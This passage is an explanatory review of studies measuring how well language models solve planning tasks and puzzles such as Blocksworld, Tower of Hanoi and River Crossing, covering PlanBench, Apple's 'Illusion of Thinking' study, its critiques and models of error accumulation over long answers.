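PlanBench is an example of a benchmark with low scores on a small, fixed range of sizes. When Valmeekam and colleagues released it in 2023, its main Blocksworld set had 600 instances, which vary a little in number of blocks and plan length. None has more than five blocks or needs more than 16 actions. The prompt explains the rules in English, gives one solved example and presents a new instance.

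GPT-4 produced a valid plan for 206 of the 600 instances, or 34.3%. InstructGPT-3, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, did so for 41, or 6.8%. When the task was to find a lowest-cost plan, GPT-4 scored 33% and InstructGPT-3 scored 5.8%.

PlanBench also includes tasks that require no planning, and these give some idea of what was going wrong. In one, the model reads a list of actions and predicts the resulting state. GPT-4 got 31.8% right and InstructGPT-3 got 0.6%. A model that cannot work out the effects of a given list of actions will have trouble writing a correct list of its own, however well it searches for a plan.

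Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that language models were, "as of right now", "pretty ineffective in reasoning about actions and change", and proposed PlanBench as a way to track progress. Other papers made the stronger claim that language models cannot plan. In 2024, the PlanBench group tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did far better than GPT-4 on the standard Blocksworld tasks, but it did much worse on obfuscated and longer tasks than on the standard ones. At the time, even the best results seemed to support the view that language models plan poorly beyond small, familiar problems.

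### Tasks with up to 477 blocks

Corrêa and colleagues tested newer models on much larger tasks. Their study first appeared in 2025, and a 2026 revision includes Gemini 3.1 Pro. They generated 45 new tasks for each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, using the competition's distribution of sizes. Because the tasks were new, the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. The Blocksworld tasks have between 5 and 477 blocks, and some have plans of more than a thousand steps.

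Each model received a task's PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and could not use tools, so it could not write and run its own planner. A validation program called VAL checked every plan, and only valid plans counted. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each task.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks. The best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234. It had won the 2023 competition's satisficing track, in which plans do not have to be optimal. GPT-5 solved 205, and the planner LAMA solved 204. Among older models, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none.

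The table gives the number of tasks solved in each domain, out of 45. For the language models, the second number is for obfuscated versions of the same tasks. The planner has only one number because obfuscation does not affect it.

| Domain and range of sizes | Scorpion Maidu | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 5–477 blocks | 29 | 19 / 3 | 21 / 12 | 34 / 31 |
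| Childsnack, 4–284 children | 23 | 33 / 28 | 38 / 33 | 44 / 40 |
| Floortile, 12–899 tiles | 21 | 5 / 0 | 10 / 3 | 25 / 18 |
| Miconic, 1–470 passengers | 45 | 27 / 14 | 35 / 28 | 36 / 35 |
| Rovers, 1–29 rovers | 31 | 9 / 5 | 14 / 10 | 16 / 15 |
| Sokoban, 1–78 boxes | 22 | 10 / 0 | 15 / 7 | 15 / 14 |
| Spanner, 1–474 spanners | 30 | 38 / 34 | 45 / 38 | 45 / 44 |
| Transport, 3–49 vehicles | 33 | 16 / 9 | 27 / 21 | 30 / 34 |
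| All 360 tasks | 234 | 157 / 93 | 205 / 152 | 245 / 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall lead of 11 tasks depends on the choice of domains. It solved 45 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu in Blocksworld, Childsnack, Floortile and Spanner combined, and 34 fewer in the other four domains. Without Childsnack, Scorpion Maidu would lead by 211 tasks to 201. Chance may also have affected the result, since each model had a single attempt. It is safest to conclude that the best language model and the best planner were about equally good on this set, though the language model needed far more computing power than the planners, which typically finish within seconds on one processor core.

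Obfuscation lowered every model's total, but by very different amounts. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 fewer tasks, a drop of about 6%. GPT-5's total fell by 26% and DeepSeek-R1's by 41%, while GPT-4.1 went from 20 tasks to none. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning for the obfuscated tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

Gemini's reasoning text also shows that it often recognized a domain behind the random names. It identified Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes on a grid, from the structure of the actions alone. Corrêa and colleagues found that it consistently recognized Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport but never the other four domains. It lost a net total of seven tasks in each group, though it should have lost more in the domains it didn't recognize if its success had depended on recognition.

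The totals by domain still do not give a difficulty curve. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 34 out of 45 in Blocksworld could mean that it solved almost every task up to some number of blocks and none beyond that, or that it solved about three-quarters of the tasks at every size. Corrêa and colleagues report the lengths of the plans that models found. Several plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps in Miconic. These models can therefore produce long plans, but we would also need to know how many tasks of similar length they failed to judge how reliably they do so.

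### Where accuracy falls in Blocksworld

No later results on these 360 tasks appear to be available, but other studies have tested newer models on PlanBench and on larger Blocksworld problems. PlanBench has become too easy for some models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) uses four of its datasets, including an obfuscated version of Blocksworld. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of the problems on average with no special method. A system that uses PDDL and a team of AI agents did no better with the same model, because there was almost no room for improvement. The system did improve the score of GPT-5.4, which performed much worse without it.

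In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide the range of difficulty that PlanBench lacks. They wrote 200 Blocksworld problems in English, with between 5 and 100 blocks, and gave them to three models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When the models had to write the plans themselves, the two reasoning models showed some ability with five blocks, the largest number in PlanBench, but all three models scored 20% or less with 30 blocks.

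Gemini 3 Flash thus scored 97% on PlanBench but close to the minimum on Blocksworld problems with 30 blocks. The two results don't form a single curve, because the prompts differed and only one of the four PlanBench datasets was a version of Blocksworld. But they show that a high PlanBench score is little evidence of how well a model will do on larger problems.

Jiang and colleagues' results seem to contradict those of Corrêa and colleagues. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of the 45 Blocksworld tasks, so it must have solved many with more than 30 blocks unless most of the tasks were very small. If their sizes were evenly spaced from 5 to 477 blocks, only three would have had 30 or fewer. One likely reason for the difference is the choice of model, since Flash models are smaller and cheaper than Pro models. The form of the task may also matter. Corrêa and colleagues supplied PDDL files, two solved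 examples and a checklist, while Jiang and colleagues described each arrangement of blocks in English. Neither study varies these factors separately, so the cause remains uncertain.

Jiang and colleagues also had the models translate each problem into PDDL instead of solving it. Gemini 3 Flash scored 100% on this task at every size up to 100 blocks. The score counts correct translations rather than finished plans, because the classical planner ran out of time on the larger problems. The researchers instead compared the model's PDDL file with the correct one and counted a perfect match as a success. Even so, the result resembles the one for AutoToS in Countdown, where a language model did better by preparing the work for another program than by doing the whole search itself.

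### Why the two verdicts moved in opposite directions

Scores in the 24 Game were high on the original puzzles, lower on new four-number puzzles, and lower still on larger ones, so it was a mistake to expect the original score to hold for other puzzles. GPT-4's 74% is still a correct result for the 100 puzzles it was tested on, but it is weak evidence that Tree of Thoughts is a good general method for planning. With other models that had done well on the original set, the same method solved fewer than 10% of slightly larger puzzles.

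The original PlanBench scores were low, and they were reasonable evidence about the models tested. A model that fails on most tasks with five blocks will probably fail on most tasks with fifty. The later study supports this, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 together solved only 20 of the 720 standard tasks they attempted. It was a mistake to extend the conclusion to language models in general, including ones that did not exist yet.

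Results from newer models showed that this verdict was out of date, and Gemini 3 Flash's scores on PlanBench would have been enough without the larger tasks. The larger tasks were useful for comparing language models with classical planners. Five-block tasks are poorly suited to this comparison because a planner solves all of them and a strong language model solves nearly all.

The correction on planning is likely to last longer than the one on Countdown because it already includes models from 2026. The low Countdown scores come from models released in 2024, before most of the progress in reasoning models. Katz and colleagues' instances with four to ten numbers number only 700, and a new run with a current model could change the verdict on Countdown too.

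## What did the 2025 puzzle sweep find, and what survived criticism?

Unlike the Countdown and Blocksworld studies, which widened existing tests, Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking*, published by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues in June 2025, was designed as a difficulty sweep. It tests reasoning models on puzzles that take from a few moves to thousands, and reports that their accuracy falls almost to zero within that range. Critics soon found faults in the design, including some puzzles that were impossible to solve. The researchers revised the paper and added replies, and it appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

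### Four puzzles and paired models

The study uses Tower of Hanoi, a version of Blocksworld and two other puzzles, including Checker Jumping. In Checker Jumping, N red checkers stand at the left end of a row and N blue ones at the right end, with one empty cell between them. The two colors have to change places. A checker can only move forward, either by sliding into the empty cell or by jumping over one checker of the other color into it. Every red checker has to pass every blue one, which takes N² jumps. Each of the 2N checkers travels N + 1 cells, so together they travel 2N² + 2N. Each jump covers two cells, so the jumps cover 2N² and the remaining 2N cells take one slide each. The total is N² + 2N moves, or 24 for four checkers of each color.

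In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents have to cross a river in a boat that cannot travel empty. An actor may never be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat holds two people when there are two or three pairs, and three people when there are more. Three pairs need 11 crossings. River Crossing has no simple formula for solution length because, as *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) points out, the length depends on the size of the boat as well as the number of pairs.

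The study's version of Blocksworld, called Blocks World, allows three stacks, and moving a block from one stack to another counts as one move. The blocks start in two stacks in alphabetical order, and the goal is a single stack in which blocks from the two alternate. The number of moves needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of blocks.

Each prompt explains the puzzle, shows the answer format and asks for a complete list of moves. A simulator then carries out the moves one by one. Unnecessary moves do not matter, but a single illegal move makes the whole answer wrong.

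The study mainly compares thinking models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, with closely related models that don't. The researchers ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini at two levels of effort and a smaller model from the R1 family. The NeurIPS version adds a third pair, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B.

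Each model gave 25 answers at each size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens per answer. Some of the published percentages must come from a different number of answers, perhaps because the researchers kept only answers in the requested format. For example, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy with eight disks was 18.2%, which could be 4 out of 22 but cannot be a whole number out of 25.

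### What the math benchmarks could not show

The researchers first compared the same pairs of thinking and non-thinking models on three fixed sets of math problems. They gave both models in a pair the same total number of tokens and measured how often at least one of a model's answers was right. On MATH-500, the thinking and non-thinking models did about equally well. Thinking helped more on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American high-school competition, and still more on the 2025 problems.

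Thinking may help models more on harder problems. But the newer problems were also less likely to be in the training data, so non-thinking models may have had fewer memorized answers. People did better on the 2025 competition than on the 2024 one, which suggests that the 2025 problems were not harder. The three benchmarks differ in age, content and difficulty, so comparing them cannot show which explanation is right.

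The puzzle sweep varied the size of the puzzles while keeping the rules the same, and the benefit of thinking depended on size. On small puzzles, non-thinking models did as well as thinking models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, thinking models were clearly more accurate. On large puzzles, both kinds of model failed. A benchmark with puzzles of one size would have found only one of these patterns. Depending on the size they chose, its designers could have concluded that thinking is unnecessary, that it is valuable, or that it makes no difference.

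The equal token budget favors models with short answers, because they get more attempts. This may explain part of the non-thinking models' lead on small puzzles, but they were about as accurate as the thinking models when the researchers compared single answers.

### The collapse and the drop in thinking

Every reasoning model's accuracy fell to zero or close to it at some puzzle size, which differed between models. In Tower of Hanoi, the models began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which need 127 and 255 moves. DeepSeek-R1 still had some success with eight disks but collapsed at nine. In Checker Jumping, the collapse came at about four checkers of each color. In River Crossing, it mostly came at three pairs, which need only 11 crossings. The June version, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Did Apple researchers overstate “The Illusion of Thinking” in reasoning models* (2025),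 described accuracy as "collapsing to zero", which the revision changed to "near-zero".

The models also wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, until they approached the size at which their accuracy collapsed. They then wrote less, although most answers were well below the token limit. The drop was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues see this as a sign of a basic limit on how well reasoning models can use additional computation.

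In its reasoning text on small puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. In one example with two disks, it found the three-move solution at once and then repeated it six times. On medium-sized puzzles, correct solutions tended to appear late, and on the largest none appeared. In a River Crossing puzzle with two pairs, the model wrongly flagged legal moves three times, then missed a real violation in its final answer.

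The researchers also put an algorithm for solving the puzzle in the prompt, and the collapse came at about the same size. For Tower of Hanoi, this was the standard recursive method, so a model only had to carry it out. The algorithm for Checker Jumping is much less helpful because it tries every possible move and backs up from dead ends, so a model following it would still have to search for the solution. The Hanoi result is therefore the better evidence that these models had trouble carrying out a method they had been given.

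### River Crossing puzzles with no solution

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people. The first version of Apple's study included these unsolvable puzzles and counted every answer to them as a failure.

River Crossing instances with six or more pairs and a three-person boat can be shown to have no solution without a computer search. Whenever there are agents on both banks, every actor must be with their own agent, so each bank holds only complete pairs. All the agents start on the left. A crossing that puts agents on both banks can bring over at most three of them, which leaves at most three pairs on the right. Someone must then take the boat back. The boat has room for only one complete pair, and any other legal return trip puts all the agents back on the left. If one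 pair returns, at most two pairs remain on the right. With six pairs, at least four agents are then on the left, too many for the boat, and sending one pair over again just restores the previous position. With five pairs, only three agents are on the left, and they can cross together.

In the revision, the researchers removed the puzzles with six or more pairs. They write that the puzzle's dynamics "shift considerably" at that size, where the best boat capacity is four, but never state that the original puzzles were impossible. They argue that their main finding still holds because most models had already failed at three pairs. This is a good defense of the collapse itself, since the impossible puzzles only added scores of zero at sizes beyond it.

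However, the correction leaves only four sizes, from two pairs to five, and the boat gains a seat between three pairs and four. If accuracy changes at that point, either the extra pair or the extra seat could be the cause. River Crossing therefore shows much less about how accuracy changes with difficulty than the original range of sizes suggested.

Lawsen's paper originally listed two authors, Lawsen and "C. Opus" of Anthropic, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The second name refers to Anthropic's model Claude Opus. In a revised version, Lawsen credits the model with most of the writing and himself with the main idea, the experiments and the discovery of the River Crossing error. He later explained that he had not meant the paper as a serious rebuttal. Kellogg (2025), in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*, quotes a passage in which Lawsen calls the paper "obvious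 satire" that readers could not tell from real submissions.

The Decoder, an AI news site, describes Lawsen's paper as a joke filled with errors. So does Marcus, who thinks Apple's conclusions are basically correct, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. These are good reasons to check each of the paper's arguments, but the River Crossing argument is right regardless of how Lawsen wrote the paper.

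### Room for long answers

Lawsen also objects that the answers to large Tower of Hanoi puzzles do not fit within the output limit. A move takes about 10 tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens allows about 6,400 moves. Twelve disks need 4,095 moves, or about 41,000 tokens, while thirteen need 8,191, or about 82,000. A model with this limit will fail with thirteen disks if it has to list every move, however well it understands the puzzle.

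An earlier version of Lawsen's calculation put the limit at six or seven disks, close to where the models had collapsed. It assumed a model would write out the whole list of moves again at every step. Lawsen corrected the calculation after readers pointed out that models don't do this. He accepts that the models collapse well before the corrected limit, but argues that they choose to stop early, and cites an answer in which a model stopped "to avoid making this too long".

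The Apple researchers responded by removing puzzles with more than twelve disks. They also pointed out that eight disks need only 255 moves, which would take about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's estimate, or 4% of the limit. In failed answers for eight disks, the first error typically came after 40 or 50 moves. With ten disks, it came within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves. Neither a lack of space nor a decision to cut the answer short would explain an illegal move so early in the list. They also found that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when they removed random sampling. Length could still matter near the top of the remaining range, though, because the answer for twelve disks would leave only about 23,000 tokens for reasoning.

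Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy with fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for reliable statistics. The result suggests that the models knew the method. But the same short program works for any number of disks, so this version hardly gets harder as the puzzle grows. Unlike Apple's version, it does not test whether a model can carry out hundreds of moves without a mistake.

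A less prominent objection is that some models may have been told to find the shortest solution, even though the simulator accepted any valid one. Finding a shortest solution is much harder than finding any solution. Lawsen quotes a Blocks World prompt that includes the phrase "minimum sequence of moves". The Blocks World prompt in the revised *Illusion of Thinking* requests only a sequence of moves, but in the paper's two-disk Hanoi example, Claude's reasoning mentions an instruction to find the minimum sequence. If some models were given the harder task, their failures are weaker evidence that they couldn't find a valid plan.

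Critics also disagreed about why models write less when puzzles become very large. Lawrence Chan of METR, quoted in The Decoder, thinks a model shows good judgment when it looks for an alternative to thousands of error-prone steps. This explanation fits large Hanoi puzzles well but is less convincing for puzzles with short solutions.

### A retest with Gemini 2.5 Pro

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the objections about output length and impossible puzzles using another reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten trials per setting.

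The Tower of Hanoi retest used three to ten disks, and each prompt called for only a few moves. Each new prompt started from the position that the previous moves had reached. No single answer had to be long, but the model still failed consistently at around eight disks. This supports the Apple researchers' view that the output limit was not the main cause of the collapse. However, a full solution still required as many correct moves as before, so one mistake could still spoil a long solution.

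The amount of reasoning per request also dropped when the puzzle became too hard. Each request called for only a few moves, so a tendency to avoid long answers probably doesn't fully explain the drop. In another version, two copies of the model took turns and began to have trouble at four disks, often moving disks back and forth legally without getting closer to the goal. They kept using many tokens even when they failed, so the drop in reasoning depends partly on how researchers set up the task.

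For River Crossing, the researchers used only solvable puzzles, with two to 100 pairs and boats for two, three or four people. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It also had little trouble with the puzzles with a two-person boat, including the three-pair puzzle that most of the models Apple tested had failed to solve. The hardest puzzles were those with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

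The solution for 100 pairs takes 197 crossings but is very simple. Two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, repeatedly, until the last two pairs cross. Actors and agents always travel in complete pairs, so the rule is never broken. With five pairs and a boat for three, by contrast, the three remaining agents have to cross together at exactly the right moment. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest that such puzzles are hard because they have very few solutions. But they also suggest that a boat for three allows more solutions when there are more than five pairs, although by their own criterion those puzzles have no solutions.

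The retest shows that not all reasoning models of 2025 failed at River Crossing. It also shows that the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty unless you also consider the size of the boat.

### Twenty-five answers to the same problem

Standard Tower of Hanoi has one instance for each number of disks, because the starting position and the goal are always the same. Checker Jumping also has one instance per size, as does River Crossing once the size of the boat is fixed. Blocks World allows many instances per size, but Apple's study used a single arrangement for each number of blocks. Every point on the study's difficulty curves therefore comes from repeated answers to one problem.

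Twenty-five answers give a rough estimate of how reliably a model solves that problem. If none of the 25 is correct, the model's true success rate on it is probably below about 11%. But they don't show how much accuracy varies between problems of the same size. In Blocks World, for instance, the alternating goal forces a model to take both stacks apart completely, while another arrangement of the same blocks might need only two or three moves. With 2,500 answers, the estimate for the chosen arrangement would be more precise, but it still wouldn't show whether that arrangement was typical.

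This also affects the shape of the curve. Suppose a model always solves half of all ten-block arrangements and never solves the other half. Its accuracy would be about 50% on a test with many arrangements, but either 0% or 100% on a test with only one. If the model could solve the one nine-block arrangement tested but not the ten-block one, the curve would fall from 100% to 0% in a single step, even if the model's average accuracy across all arrangements had hardly changed.

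Tower of Hanoi can have more variety too. Each disk can be on any of the three pegs, and the size rule determines the order on each peg, so N disks have 3^N legal positions (6,561 for eight disks). Any two of these can serve as the start and the goal. But the shortest solutions would then differ in length, so a researcher would have to record the optimal plan length as well as the number of disks.

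In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) generated 100 different problems at each of 12 sizes for four simple tasks, such as adding a list of numbers. They tested five models from the R1 family, with up to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy declined along a smooth exponential curve. These tasks are very different from Apple's, so the result isn't evidence that Apple's curves would also have been smooth with more instances.

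Laber and colleagues tested many problems, but the models answered each one only once at each random-sampling setting. Apple's study has the opposite gap, with repeated answers to few problems.

### What holds for early 2025 models, and what newer models can do

The collapse is a solid result for the models Apple tested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini failed at solvable puzzles after doing well on smaller versions, even though they had plenty of room for the answer. Thinking let models solve somewhat larger puzzles before they failed. The drop in thinking is also well supported, but its cause is uncertain. The evidence for a fundamental limit on reasoning models in general is much weaker, since it comes from a few models and only one problem at each size.

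Newer models do better on these puzzles. In April 2026, Utsho and colleagues reported results for six models on puzzles that included Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking, which allows a comparison with Apple's study. On puzzles with many constraints or steps, Claude typically collapsed between the first and third difficulty levels, while GPT-5 Pro reached the fifth or sixth level on most of the puzzles. In River Crossing, only GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro remained reliable as difficulty rose.

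But the newer models did not entirely avoid the collapse. At the fourth level of Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still succeeded. The study groups its results into levels, so they do not directly show the number of disks or pairs at which models begin to fail.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, got models much further in Checker Jumping by giving them the best strategy and asking for one step at a time. Their system requests each step several times. If the answers disagree, it has the model work out the next eight steps from the current and previous positions, then takes a vote. GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle with 17 checkers of each color, which takes 323 moves, in 80% of runs, while the models Apple tested had collapsed at about 24 moves. Apple's test required the whole solution in one answer, and when it supplied an algorithm for this puzzle, that algorithm was a search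 procedure rather than the best strategy, so the difference in results can't be attributed to better models alone.

In Blocks World, the models Apple tested had all collapsed by 30 blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on Corrêa and colleagues' Blocksworld tasks suggest that this threshold is also out of date, although the two studies used different arrangements and prompts. No one appears to have published results for the leading models of late 2026 on Apple's four puzzles, so the sizes at which those models collapse are unknown.

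## Does failure at large sizes show a limit of reasoning or a build-up of small errors?

In many puzzles, a larger instance also needs a longer answer. Each extra disk in Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, so a plot of accuracy against the number of disks also shows accuracy against answer length. The collapse that Apple's study found could mean that models can't reason about larger puzzles, or that they make each move as accurately as before but have more chances to make a mistake.

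### How small errors multiply

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step makes the whole answer wrong. If the steps are independent, the model gets all T steps right with probability p^T. Lawsen applies this formula to an answer of 10,000 tokens, counting each token as a step. A model with p = 0.9999 would succeed about 37% of the time, and one with p = 0.999 about 0.005% of the time. A test of single steps would hardly distinguish the two models, since they would score 99.99% and 99.9%.

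Under this rule, the success rate falls especially steeply in Tower of Hanoi, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the success rate. A model that gets 99.5% of moves right at every size would solve the puzzle 73% of the time with six disks, 53% with seven, 28% with eight, 8% with nine and 0.6% with ten.

Small gains in per-step accuracy, p, also greatly increase the number of steps a model can complete. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the rule to show that success falls to a level s after ln(s) / ln(p) steps. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% moves the 50% point from 69 steps to 693. In Tower of Hanoi, that tenfold gain adds only about three disks.

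### When the assumptions fail

The product rule assumes that every step has the same chance of success, that steps are independent, and that the model can't recover from an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives a more general version that needs only the last assumption. It replaces the fixed error rate with λ_t, the risk that the first fatal error comes at step t. The chance of success is then (1 − λ_1) × (1 − λ_2) × … × (1 − λ_T).

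If the risk of error varies between steps, a few hard steps can decide the outcome. Suppose a model gets 99 steps right 99.99% of the time each and one step right half the time. It will complete all 100 about 50% of the time, whereas raising its average accuracy per step to the 100th power gives about 60%. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that errors in long texts are concentrated at a small number of decisive tokens. If so, extra length lowers accuracy only slightly unless it adds more of those tokens, and accuracy falls more slowly than it would if every token carried the same risk.

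Accuracy can also fall faster than a constant error rate per step would predict. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), GPT-4o solved 78% of permutation puzzles at depth 10 and 34% at depth 30. With a constant error rate, tripling the steps should cube the success rate, which would give 47%. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar faster-than-predicted drop in accuracy on repetitive tasks that require no search.

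One possible reason for failure at large sizes is that errors lead to more errors. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. The model receives a dictionary that gives each word a number. In each turn, it looks up one word and adds its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right. But when they had to answer without thinking first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

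The researchers then rewrote the earlier answers in the conversation to make either all of them correct or a chosen share wrong. The more wrong answers a model saw, the less accurate it was at turn 100. Thinking removed this effect in the Qwen3 models. Accuracy also declined somewhat when all the earlier answers were correct, though models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect.

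This dependence matters less for puzzles in which one illegal move makes the whole answer wrong, because later mistakes don't change the score. The score depends only on the risk of an error when every earlier step was correct. There is a little evidence that this risk can rise too. In an exploratory analysis, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) counted only steps with no earlier error and, on one machine, found 3 errors in 2,682 steps before step 200 and 5 in 385 steps after it.

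Recovery can change the outcome more than either of the other assumptions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent that makes an error with probability q at each step. After an error, it recovers with probability r or fails for good with probability b at each step. With the paper's example values of q = 3% and b = 5%, about 11% of runs would survive 100 steps if recovery were impossible, and about 77% would survive if r were 50%.

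Whether a model can recover from a mistake depends on the task and the scoring. In Apple's puzzles, a model could correct a mistake in its reasoning before it wrote the final list of moves, but it couldn't take back an illegal move in that list.

### Ten disks and a growing list of moves

*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) offers a different account of how small errors build up. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to set how much each earlier token influences the next one. In a task such as addition, only a few earlier tokens matter at each step, but the model also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones. Raju and Netrapalli propose that the resulting error in the model's internal calculation grows with the length of the task, and that the model writes a wrong token once the error crosses a threshold.

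They assume that this internal error has q independent components, each normally distributed around zero, with a spread proportional to the length c. The accuracy a is then

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here Γ is the gamma function and γ is the lower incomplete gamma function. The formula gives the probability that the squares of q standard normal variables add up to less than q/(rc²). The parameter r is a noise rate per token, and q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. The general formula has c^(2α) in place of c². Raju and Netrapalli set α to 1, for errors that reinforce one another. Setting α to ½, for uncorrelated errors, fits the data about equally well but gives values of q that are harder to interpret.

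They tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all with thinking enabled, using about 200,000 prompts. The eight tasks were reversing a list, applying a chain of linear calculations, choosing non-adjacent numbers with the largest sum, Tower of Hanoi, multiplication, binary addition, and ordinary addition with and without a prescribed method. The formula fitted well for nearly every combination of task and model. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition without a prescribed method, where accuracy varied erratically with length. When the prompt prescribed a method, the formula fitted Pro's results, so the model may have been switching methods between lengths.

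The Tower of Hanoi test always uses ten disks and asks for only the first c moves. The disks' number labels are shuffled to prevent the model from reciting a memorized solution. The prompt also gives a rule for finding each move. The position of the last 1 in the binary form of the move number determines which disk to move, and that disk's rank by size determines the direction. As c increases, the answer gets longer, but the starting position and the rule stay the same. In Apple's sweep, the number of disks and the length of the answer increased together.

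Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew. With the published values of r and q, the fitted curves fall to 50% accuracy at about 130 moves for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 69 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 37 for DeepSeek-R1. The table compares Pro's fitted curve with a constant error rate that also gives 50% accuracy at 130 moves.

| Moves requested | Fitted curve for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Constant error rate |
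|---|---|---|
| 65 | 98% | 71% |
| 130 | 50% | 50% |
| 260 | 10% | 25% |
| 520 | 1% | 6% |

The fitted curve stays close to 100% for longer than the simple product rule predicts, then falls faster. Raju and Netrapalli reject that rule because it fits their data poorly. In their account, small errors accumulate inside the model's calculations, and the risk of a wrong move grows with the length of the task.

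The design separates answer length from the stated size of the puzzle, but not entirely from the number of disks that move. The first 127 moves involve only the seven smallest disks, and the eighth first moves at move 128. Answers of 128 to 255 moves all involve the same eight disks, yet Pro's fitted curve drops from about 51% to 11% over that range, so a longer answer seems to be enough to cause a steep decline.

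Raju and Netrapalli infer that the collapse comes from accumulated random errors rather than a failure of reasoning. The test supports part of this inference, because the models had a complete rule for each move and so didn't fail for lack of a method. But a good fit with two adjustable numbers doesn't show that attention noise is the cause, since other mechanisms could produce a similar curve.

A change to the multiplication prompt gives better evidence for the mechanism. The new prompt has the model attach a power of x to each digit, which should make the relevant digits easier to pick out. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with this prompt than Pro did with the ordinary one. But the new prompt also changes the method of multiplication, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

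The result may not carry over exactly to the standard puzzle. DeepSeek-R1's fitted curve implies a success rate well below 1% at 255 moves, but R1 solved Apple's eight-disk puzzle, which also takes 255 moves, 18.2% of the time. The shuffled labels or the binary rule probably made each move harder.

The disagreement is also partly about what "reasoning" means. The ten-disk test hardly measures reasoning if the word means finding a solution. But Apple's researchers think reasoning includes carrying out a known procedure without mistakes, and in that sense the models did fail at it, whatever the cause.

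### Temperature zero and short puzzles

The Apple researchers considered whether long answers fail because of random sampling. A language model normally draws each token at random according to the probabilities it has calculated, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so a collapse caused by occasional unlucky draws should disappear.

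Setting the temperature to zero did not delay DeepSeek-R1's collapse in *The Illusion of Thinking*. In Tower of Hanoi, the model collapsed at eight disks, one disk earlier than with sampling. In Blocks World, it collapsed at four blocks, whereas with sampling it solved the four-block puzzle 44.1% of the time and didn't collapse until 30 blocks.

This is good evidence against unlucky draws as the main cause, but it doesn't rule out a build-up of errors, because a model's most probable token can be wrong. In Raju and Netrapalli's account, the error arises before the model chooses a token, so temperature plays no role. The exact collapse points at temperature zero are also unreliable. The study has one puzzle per size, and repeated runs should give nearly identical answers, so a single bad line of reasoning can reduce a score to 0%.

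Failures on short puzzles are stronger evidence against the idea that long answers cause the collapse. Models solved Tower of Hanoi puzzles of roughly 100 moves more than half the time but mostly failed at an 11-move River Crossing puzzle. Solving half of the 100-move puzzles implies about 99.3% accuracy per move. At that rate, a model would complete 11 moves 93% of the time. The first error in River Crossing came as early as move 4, so its individual moves must have been much harder to get right.

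The Apple researchers suggest that the models' training data contained few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles. Another possibility is that errors build up during the reasoning. A model may have to search through many possible crossings to find a short solution, so an 11-move answer can depend on a long chain of steps. Failures on puzzles with short solutions therefore rule out the length of the final answer as a general explanation, but not the length of the reasoning behind it.

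### One step at a time

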